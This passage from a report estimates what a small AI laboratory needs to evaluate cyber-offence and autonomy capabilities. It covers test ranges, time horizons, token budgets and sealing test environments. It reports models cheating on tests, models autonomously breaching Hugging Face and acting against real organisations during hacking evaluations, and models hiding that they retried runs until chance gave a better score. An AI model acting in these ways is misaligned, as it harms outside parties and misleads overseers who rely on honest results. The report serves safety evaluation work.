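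Building the Zero Energy range took nearly 90 person-weeks, assuming four people worked on it full-time. At the median price, the 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. Skilled labour therefore accounts for nearly all the expense of a new range, which may be out of date the first time a leading model attempts it. Such a range stays useful for longer at a laboratory some way behind the leaders. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so the range can still distinguish a model at that level from the strongest ones.

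The scaffold matters in a cyber range as much as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and at first only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap. A small laboratory that had tested one of the other 17 models without the scaffold could have released it believing it was much less dangerous than Mythos.

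### What one developer's full assessment contains

OpenAI used these tests together to assess GPT-5.4. The company studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. It used professional CTF challenges to test whether the model could find advanced ways to exploit software, its own cyber range to test whether it could automate an attack from end to end, and CVE-Bench to test whether it could operate consistently enough to spread damage or avoid discovery.

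The range had 15 scenarios. The model attempted each one 16 times, and a single success counted as a pass. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15, compared with 12 for the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex. Both models failed a scenario involving a leaked password-like token, although the still older GPT-5.2-Codex had passed it. Even if all 16 attempts at a scenario fail, the true success rate could be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the attempts are independent. A much lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry many times.

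Irregular tested GPT-5.4 separately, allowing up to 1,000 turns per challenge. The model succeeded in 88% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 73% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 48% at evading detection. It averaged 11% on CyScenarioBench, which consists of longer attacks. Later in the year, Astra averaged 59% on the same benchmark.

OpenAI then treated GPT-5.4 as having reached "High", the level at which a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. As in biology, it did this as a precaution, because the model had crossed the warning line on all three in-house tests. OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber range has no active defences and less clutter than a real network, and that CVE-Bench covers only web applications. It regards strong scores on all three tests as necessary for "High" but not sufficient.

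A small company could copy this structure. Building the range would take the most work. If each scenario took three person-weeks, 15 scenarios would take 45 person-weeks, about a fifth of what the hypothetical laboratory's five safety employees can do in a year. The team would also need someone who knows how real attacks unfold, because engineers without that experience tend to build puzzles rather than realistic scenarios.

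### How far free tests can go

Much of the software is free. AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations, and tools for isolating agents, stopping a test once the result is precise enough, and analysing long transcripts. CVE-Bench and many old competition challenges are also public. With these, one engineer could probably produce a first set of scores in two or three weeks.

One weakness of public tests is contamination, in which training on published answers inflates a model's score. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. It becomes a problem when a laboratory dismisses a high score as contamination and releases the model anyway. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that scores of 95% across the board could mean companies are training on the benchmark. They could also mean that the models are very good at hacking,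 and a laboratory can't tell which from a public test.

The other weakness, saturation, matters only to a laboratory whose model does well. If a model with a strong scaffold and many attempts still cannot solve challenges that leading models solved in 2025, it is very unlikely to break into a hardened network.

But a laboratory that competes with the best open-weight models may not get a low score. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Still, free tests will soon be too easy for a laboratory that keeps pace with the leading open models.

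A reasonable middle course is to build new tasks from recently published vulnerabilities, as in the rebuilt ExploitBench. The flaws cost nothing, and the laboratory can choose ones disclosed after it finished collecting its training data. For each task, someone has to set up the vulnerable version of the software, confirm that the attack works and write the scoring code. At an assumed three days per task, 20 tasks would take 12 person-weeks. The laboratory would need to replace many of them for its next model, whose training data may include descriptions of the flaws.

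High scores also need checking, because models cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models used shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions in AISI's cyber tests. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. A flag obtained by exploiting a mistake in the test may be weak evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure. But a model that breaks the rules to reach its goal has shown a different ability, which an attacker might value. Software can pick out suspicious transcripts, but a person with security experience has to decide whether the model merely exploited a faulty test or showed an ability useful to an attacker.

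### Keeping the test away from everyone else

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the safety of its models, they breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reported that the models did this autonomously. OpenAI has thousands of employees and far more security staff than a small laboratory, yet its test still reached a company that had no part in it. Evaluators therefore have to keep strengthening the isolation of their test environments as models get better at breaking into networks, and they don't know exactly how good a model is until the test is over.

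AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise later that month in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. AISI had not built monitoring for the evaluation itself, but its general security monitoring caught the activity, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. Errors in some task instructions had also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules.

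AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By the start of October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, had restricted internet access, added monitoring during runs and reconsidered how they design tests. This took about nine weeks. A small company that stopped testing for that long would have to delay its release or go ahead without the results.

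Restricting access can also weaken the test, because an agent that can't download ordinary hacking tools may fail for that reason alone. A laboratory can avoid much of this problem by keeping local copies of the tools inside a sealed network, but someone must choose and update them. The laboratory must also separate attempts that run at the same time, since some agents in the AISI exercise found and reused accounts that another had left behind.

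*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives a fair idea of the work involved. It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to prepare staff for incidents, secure their monitoring systems, keep evidence, be able to shut an agent down, verify that containment works before restarting, and notify the government and anyone affected. A company of one hundred can follow all of this, but it needs to name the people responsible before the first run.

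Monitoring is hard for a small staff because the runs are long. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy. A week has 168 hours, so watching tests around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. A small laboratory would instead need an automatic cut-off that stops a run when the agent goes outside the task, and engineers from other teams to take turns on call. It should also group the long runs into a few short periods instead of spreading them over months.

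Somebody independent should look for flaws in the test environment before the model can exploit them. In 2026, staff from AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using AI models to search a copy of its research platform for mistakes. They found several, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. If each team contributed two people, the exercise took 12 person-weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter isolation and monitoring help but don't solve the problem of containing something much smarter than its testers. At a laboratory behind the frontier, the gap between models and testers is smaller, and good isolation should contain most of what its models can do.

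### The estimate

The following estimate is for a laboratory whose model is good enough to make public tests uninformative. It assumes 40 public challenges with 16 attempts each, 20 tasks built from recent vulnerabilities with three attempts each, and three small ranges with ten attempts each. Each range takes four person-weeks to build. The laboratory does not buy unpublished vulnerabilities or build anything like Zero Energy.

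| Work | In-house person-weeks | Bought person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, choice of tests and warning lines (once) | 4 | Occasional advice |
| Sealed environment, monitoring and automatic cut-off (once) | 14 | 4 for an outside security test |
| Setting up public challenges and checking they are solvable (once) | 4 | None |
| Tasks from recent vulnerabilities | 12, then 6 per later model | None |
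| Three small ranges (once) | 12 | None |
| Elicitation and test runs (per model) | 6 | None |
| Watching long runs (per model) | 4 | None |
| Reading transcripts (per model) | 4 | None |
| Interpretation and written findings (per model) | 2 | Outside review |
| Rechecking isolation (per later model) | 2 | None |

The figure for watching assumes that the 30 range attempts run ten at a time, with two days per batch. The figure for transcripts assumes 15 minutes on each of 300 short runs selected by software and three hours on each range attempt. The other figures, like those for biology, are judgements.

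The first round takes 62 person-weeks in-house, a little over a quarter of the safety staff's year, plus four bought from outside. Later rounds take about 24. Setup accounts for 46 of the first 62, or roughly 1,800 hours, which seems plausible given the "thousands of hours" that AISI reported in 2024 for building its first tests across all subjects. Once the tests are built, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, also from 2024, allows one to two weeks for a standard assessment and several weeks for a deeper one.

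The laboratory needs at least two people for cyber evaluations: a specialist in attacking networks and an engineer who can secure the test environment. Commercial security firms employ many people with these skills, so they should be easier to find than a virologist. The two would need about seven months to finish the first round alone. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, so tests designed at the start could be too easy by the end. Four people could finish in about four months, and they should start building the evaluations while the model is still in training.

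## What autonomy and AI research evaluations require

Autonomy tests measure how much technical work a model can finish without help. Developers run them because a model that can carry out long projects alone might develop weapons with little human input, or copy itself and keep operating outside human control. Developers also test whether a model can do AI research, because a model that can might speed up the development of more capable models. Most tasks involve programming or training models, which is close to what a small laboratory's engineers do every day, but making tasks long enough to challenge a good model is much harder.

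### The time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which works much like AISI's measure for hacking but also covers software engineering and machine learning. METR estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take skilled people longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. Their model is equivalent to

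$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log t)}}$$

where *t* is the time a human expert needs, *a* reflects the model's overall ability and *b* is how steeply its success rate drops as tasks lengthen. The chance of success is 50% when *a* − *b* log *t* is zero, so the 50% time horizon is exp(*a*/*b*). Suppose that *a* is 4.12 and *b* is 0.86, with time in minutes and natural logarithms. The 50% horizon is then 120 minutes and the 80% horizon only 24, in line with the finding by Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long.

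The same curve gives this model a 14% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 16 hours, so a model with a two-hour horizon may still complete longer tasks. The chance also varies among tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Because the average doesn't reliably predict performance on a particular task, a developer worried about a particular dangerous project should test tasks that resemble it.

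The curve also treats every tenfold increase in human time as equally hard for the model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. A laboratory that sees its first models make the easier jump could badly misjudge how soon its next model will reach a threshold.

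### What one measurement involves

METR starts by getting access to the model and learning how it behaves. An unreleased model may need special access controls and have unfamiliar faults in its interface. For an open-weight model, METR has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and retains no data, because some test tasks are private. A laboratory testing its own model can skip most of this work.

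Staff then try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next, the model makes six independent attempts at each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in total. In theory the runs take a day, but staff often have to restart some of the runs because the test software breaks or tasks need repair.

Checking for cheating takes more human effort. Language models and keyword searches pick out suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before finalising the scores. Staff also check whether the model had a large enough token budget. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks for an organisation that has measured more than 20 models. A team doing it for the first time would probably take longer.

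### What the tasks cost to make

METR's original set had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research. The other 66 take a person 30 seconds or less, and METR wrote them to measure older, weaker models.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours (about 63 person-weeks), to find out how long the tasks take people. The participants averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended leading universities. Nearly all the hours went on HCAST and RE-Bench, where 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so each success required almost nine hours of skilled work, counting failed attempts. The timing alone would cost about $300,000 at $119 an hour, the salary rate that Jaffe and Sherburn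 (2026) used in *TasteVal*, a test of research ability.

The tasks also need maintenance. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. Two in five of the original tasks therefore needed changing or removing within a year. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mostly because of the new task set and random variation between runs. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half.

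The new set includes 31 tasks that should take people at least eight hours. METR has measured human times for only five of them and relies on estimates for the other 26, although these tasks matter most in evaluating a capable model.

Errors in the human times matter more to a developer comparing one model with a fixed threshold than to a forecaster interested in the trend. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

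### When models outgrow the tasks

A time horizon is reliable only if the model fails enough long tasks to show where its success rate drops to 50%. By early 2026, the leading models were failing too few. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On May 8, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

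An interval that wide is nearly useless for a release decision. If a developer had set its threshold at 40 hours, the Opus 4.6 result could have come from a model far below it or well past it. Halving the uncertainty would take roughly four times as many long tasks, assuming the new tasks varied as much as the old ones.

In July, METR (2026) proposed a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people become better value than the model. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, it gives credit for partial progress, and it counts the cost of labour and computing. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to cut the time needed to train a small language model. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,400. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated expenditure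 horizons between zero and $3,000.

Some of the agents' progress was luck, as the apparent improvements by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final versions of the training method. Even so, the approach could suit a small company, because two interviews and a public record of past improvements replaced hundreds of timed attempts. The human baseline is very rough, and the contest covers only work with a clear numerical goal. A developer that has trained its model on the contest would also get a misleading result.

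METR published its newest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

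The open-ended tasks need human judges. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. A small laboratory therefore can't count on its own model to write the next set of tests, and it would need experienced evaluators to recognize good ones.

A laboratory eighteen months behind the leaders can still use the existing tasks. In late 2026, its model would resemble Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5, whose time horizons METR estimates at 101 to 214 minutes. A model only seven months behind would resemble the leaders of May 2026, when METR issued its warning.

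As in biology, low scores are more informative than high ones. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier work. If a model cannot complete four-hour tasks of this kind after serious elicitation, it is very unlikely to be able to run a research programme by itself. A model that completes 40-hour tasks may still be unable to run one, so its developer needs other tests to find out.

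### Testing research ability

TasteVal tests whether a model can design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It has eight tasks in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent carries them out. Every model is given the same agent, so its own coding skill has little effect on the result. Each run ends after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours in total.

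Jaffe and Sherburn score a model by how much computing time it needs to match the best human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and results differ greatly between them.

Jaffe and Sherburn built the tasks themselves, spending an average of 30 hours on each, or six person-weeks in all. They reviewed each task's written plan and then the results of trial runs by AI agents. Finally, a person tried to cheat on the task and then to solve it. Jaffe and Sherburn revised or discarded any task that failed a check.

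The human baseline cost far more than the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and had at least two attempt each task. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, so one run by each expert would cost about $219,000. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, so six runs on each of the eight tasks would cost about $13,500. Once a laboratory has the human results, it can therefore test later models fairly cheaply, as long as the tasks stay secret and hard enough.

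Two people built TasteVal, which is encouraging for a small company, though both had already worked on MLE-bench, an earlier test of machine learning engineering. They keep TasteVal's tasks private, so another laboratory would have to negotiate access or write its own tasks.

TasteVal makes research easier than usual because the model gets a quick and accurate score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring from two models on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although the drop was not statistically significant. The test also gives the model its research problem, so it can't show whether the model would choose a good one. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature.

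*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested directly whether models can come up with new ideas. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recently published method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. The published paper provided the human comparison, so Epoch didn't have to pay anyone to attempt the task. At TasteVal's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, each model's compute would cost about $7,500.

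Researchers still had to check the work closely. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing, and Sol left it out. A reviewer who couldn't tell a real improvement from noise would have overestimated both models. The comparison also went out of date before Owen and Bye published it, because newer models had probably seen the paper in training. A laboratory using this design would need a new paper for almost every model.

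It could avoid that by using its own unpublished research, if it keeps the work out of its training data. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two such tests, in which agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both. A company with 65 people building models has plenty of unpublished questions and staff who know the answers, although an outsider should check their grading.

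Surveying the staff is cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret. METR cites a survey in which 4 of 18 respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. Controlled trials of productivity have also become difficult to run. In a recent METR study, some developers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up. METR now considers that trial design unreliable, partly because developers run several agents at once, which makes it hard to time a single task.

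The computing these tests need varies widely. *ImportAI 449* describes PostTrainBench, which limits each run to 10 hours on one H100. OpenRSI, a project to test research agents on large-scale model development, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. A small laboratory can learn a good deal from the tests that need the least computing, which its engineers can repeat to see how much the scores vary.

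### Whether ordinary engineers can do this

A small laboratory's engineers should be able to run these tests without new specialists, because they already manage training runs and debug agents. They are also well placed to spot an implausibly good training result. METR now runs its tests on AISI's Inspect and publishes its analysis code. Two or three engineers could probably repeat METR's procedure on an existing set of tasks within a month.

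Building long tasks is much harder, even for good programmers. A long task has to be a single piece of work that doesn't divide easily into shorter ones. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The instructions must also make sense to someone who has never seen the company's systems, and software must be able to score the result. Few real projects meet those conditions. Someone then has to complete the task to prove that it is possible, which takes a week for a week-long task.

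To save money, a laboratory might take tasks from its own code and time its own engineers on them. This would make the model look much less capable. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on issues from METR's own code, and that the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A model with a ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times could appear to have a horizon of two hours or less if the laboratory used its own engineers' times, and the laboratory could wrongly conclude that the model was below a threshold it had crossed.

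Using outsiders on long tasks is expensive. Suppose the laboratory wants to time three successful human attempts at each of ten 40-hour tasks. If half the attempts fail, as roughly half did for HCAST and RE-Bench, it needs 60 attempts. If each lasts the full 40 hours, they would cost about $286,000 at $119 an hour. It would be harder to find dozens of skilled engineers who are free for a week and don't already know the task than to pay for them.

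The people who write the tests also have to keep them from the people who prepare the training data. These are usually different teams in a large company, but in a company of one hundred the same engineer may do both jobs. The best task builders are also likely to be the people the company most wants working on its next model.

### The estimate

The following estimate assumes that the laboratory's model has a time horizon below 16 hours and that the laboratory has obtained an existing set of tasks with recorded human completion times. It also assumes about 1,000 runs, of which software flags 150 for two people to review for half an hour each. The laboratory builds four research tasks like those in TasteVal and hires two outside experts for each, at 75 hours per expert. It bases two more tests on its own unpublished research and reuses the sealed environment from its cyber tests. Figures without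 a stated basis are judgements.

| Work | In-house person-weeks | Bought person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, choice of tests and warning lines (once) | 3 | Occasional advice |
| Installing the tasks and test software (once) | 4 | None |
| Building four research tasks (once) | 6 | 15 for human baselines |
| Elicitation on a development set (per model) | 2 | None |
| Test runs, restarts and repairs (per model) | 3 | None |
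| Checking for cheating (per model) | 4 | None |
| Running and auditing the research tasks (per model) | 2 | None |
| Two tests from unpublished research (per model) | 3 | Outside check of the grading |
| Interpretation and written findings (per model) | 2 | Outside review |
| Ten new 40-hour tasks (only if the model outgrows the set) | 20 | 60 for human baselines |

Without the ten new tasks, the first round takes 29 person-weeks of in-house work, about an eighth of the safety staff's time for the year, plus 15 person-weeks bought from outside. Later rounds take about 16 person-weeks in-house, as long as the tasks remain hard enough. Two engineers could finish the first round in three and a half months.

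If the model becomes too capable for the existing tasks to measure, the work for the first round rises to 49 person-weeks in-house and 75 from contractors. The in-house figure includes a week to design each new task and another week for someone to solve it. The laboratory would have to order the human baselines months before it knew how capable the model was, or delay the release while contractors worked through the tasks.

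## How much compute a credible result takes

The estimates in person-weeks leave out the cost of the computing. When a model works as an agent, that cost is roughly

$$C = T \times R \times K \times P + E + F$$

where *T* is the number of tasks, *R* the runs per task, *K* the tokens used per run and *P* the price per token. *E* covers the test environments and *F* any extra training. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.

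Suppose a laboratory runs 200 tasks five times each, at $5 per million tokens. The 1,000 runs cost $12,500 if each uses 2.5 million tokens and $250,000 if each uses 50 million. AISI has used both figures as token limits on its hacking tasks, so the choice of limit alone can change the cost by a factor of 20.

### What a token costs in practice

A price of $5 per million tokens is too high for most agent runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, $0.85 per million tokens, the two totals fall to $2,125 and $42,500.

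The price is low because of caching. At every step the agent resends the whole history of the run to the model, and all of that text counts towards the token total. Providers store text they have already processed and charge less to reread it, usually a tenth of the normal input price according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Opus 4.5 costs $5 per million tokens of new input and $25 per million of output. If 98% of a run's tokens are reread, 1% are newly stored and 1% are output, the average is $0.80 per million, close to AISI's figure. Without caching it would be about $5.20.

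Estimates that charge every token at the output price can be far too high. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) discusses a widely repeated figure of $12,500 for one range attempt by Claude Mythos Preview, which was calculated this way for 100 million tokens. Crosley's own estimate is a few hundred dollars. Newer models can also be cheaper to run. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the same mix of tokens would cost about $0.70 per million.

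A laboratory testing its own model pays for chips instead of tokens. Its cost depends on how fast the chips process text and whether its software caches well. Prices for open-weight models give a rough idea of that cost. AISI estimated $46 for a 100-million-token run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Reflection AI's main chip contract costs about $205,000 an hour, so even the $250,000 version of the example would cover only 73 minutes of it. The laboratory still has to take those chips away from training or customers. Extra chips also do little to speed up a single long run, because each step depends on the one before.

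A laboratory may find it harder to compare its model with a rival's than to pay for the runs. The public version of Fable 5.2 passes many biology and hacking queries to weaker models, so a laboratory that tested it without special access would underestimate Fable 5.2's capabilities.

Test environments add little to the cost of simple tasks. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for an isolated container in which a model can run code, so 1,000 runs of ten hours each would cost about $500. A cyber range costs more because every attempt needs its own network. The network in The Last Ones has about 20 machines.

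### How measured ability grows with the token budget

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, found that models' success rate on hacking tasks rose steadily as the token limit increased. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit was above 10 million tokens. For frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

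A low token limit understates a model's ability most on long tasks. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. An evaluator who sets the same limit for every task, high enough for the short ones, therefore stops the model too early on the long ones, which are usually the most relevant to severe harm.

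Newer models also gain more from a higher token limit. AISI's estimate that hacking horizons double every 4.7 months came from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens. For models released in the year to July 2026, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A laboratory that tests every generation at the same low limit could underestimate both what its latest model can do and how quickly its models are improving.

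The effect of more compute varies by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside hacking. They replaced old parts of long runs with summaries so that the models could keep working, and they let the models submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
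|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests already had large budgets, so there was less left to gain. The medical result suggests that written questions in biology may not need huge budgets either, though HealthBench tests clinical conversations, not laboratory work. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its work and try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they did not. A hacker often gets such feedback from the target, whereas a novice growing cells may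 wait days for it. The scores also count a task as solved if any submission was correct, so they overstate how much the models would help a user who can't tell which answer to trust.

### Why a small budget can miss a dangerous capability

An elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test finds and the ability a determined user could get from the same model. Token limits are one of the simplest causes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled:

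$$S(B) \approx S(B_0) + g\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)$$

Here *S* is the success rate, *B*₀ the original budget, *B* the new one and *g* the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the developer's warning line were 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, which cost roughly $12 at $0.85 per million. A developer that stopped at 2 million would report 5% and might apply no extra safeguards.

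*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on cyber ranges by up to 59%, with no plateau, and that the operator needed no technical sophistication to get this gain. An attacker without special skill could therefore do the same.

Many short attempts cannot replace a long one. With 2.5 billion tokens, a laboratory could do 1,000 runs of 2.5 million tokens each or 50 runs of 50 million. No model that AISI tested finished the cyber range The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so all 1,000 shorter runs would have failed on it.

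A better plan is to run all the tasks at a moderate token limit, then raise the limit on the most important ones until the results level off. Short runs can still help with the first step. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens, although their full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, capped at 50 million. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs may therefore show that a model is stronger than the last one without showing which new tasks it can do.

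### Whether an attacker would pay for long runs

Long runs are cheap, which makes it hard for a developer to defend a low token limit by arguing that few attackers would spend more. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. A run that used all 50 million tokens at $0.85 per million would cost $42.50, about 3% of the cost of 12 hours of skilled labour at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used. In their own research tests, a model's run also cost about 3% as much as an expert's. A billion-token run would cost $850, less than a fifth of a week's pay at the same hourly rate.

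Even when runs are cheap, spending more does not always help. In the July note that proposed the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) argues that on most tasks today, agents' returns to extra spending diminish sooner than people's. At some point, an attacker would do better to hire a person. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker watching costs would stop at the low point, but one who needs a single success against a valuable target may spend well beyond it.

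The choice of scaffold can matter more than the budget. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes two agents on a web-browsing test. One cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of the tasks, while the other cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. A laboratory should therefore try several scaffolds before it spends heavily on one.

### How many failures it takes to rule something out

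If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate after *n* runs without a success:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails a task in all six attempts, the usual number in METR's tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 39%. If it fails all sixty of sixty attempts, the bound is 4.9%. After *n* attempts with no success, an attacker who can try *k* times has a chance of up to 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, a laboratory needs about 58 test runs, all of them failures, for every attempt the attacker might make.

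The table applies this to one range task, at $85 per run and with an attacker who makes 20 attempts. It assumes someone spends three hours reading each transcript.

| Runs with no success | Upper bound on success rate | Attacker's chance in 20 attempts, at most | Computing | Reading (person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | over 99% | $510 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% | $5,100 | 4.5 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18% | $25,415 | 22 |
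| 1,168 | 0.26% | 5% | $99,280 | 88 |

Software can reduce the reading by picking out suspicious runs, but somebody has to establish that the failures were real. Hugging Face reports that roughly 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks had errors in the test environment. If a laboratory had to discard that share of its 60 clean runs, the bound would rise from 4.9% to 8%.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. A thousand failed attempts at The Last Ones, each with 2.5 million tokens, would give an upper bound of 0.3%, even for a model that often succeeds with 100 million. Pooling tasks can also mislead. Six failures on each of ten tasks give an upper bound of 4.9% on the average success rate, but the rate on any one task could still be as high as 39%.

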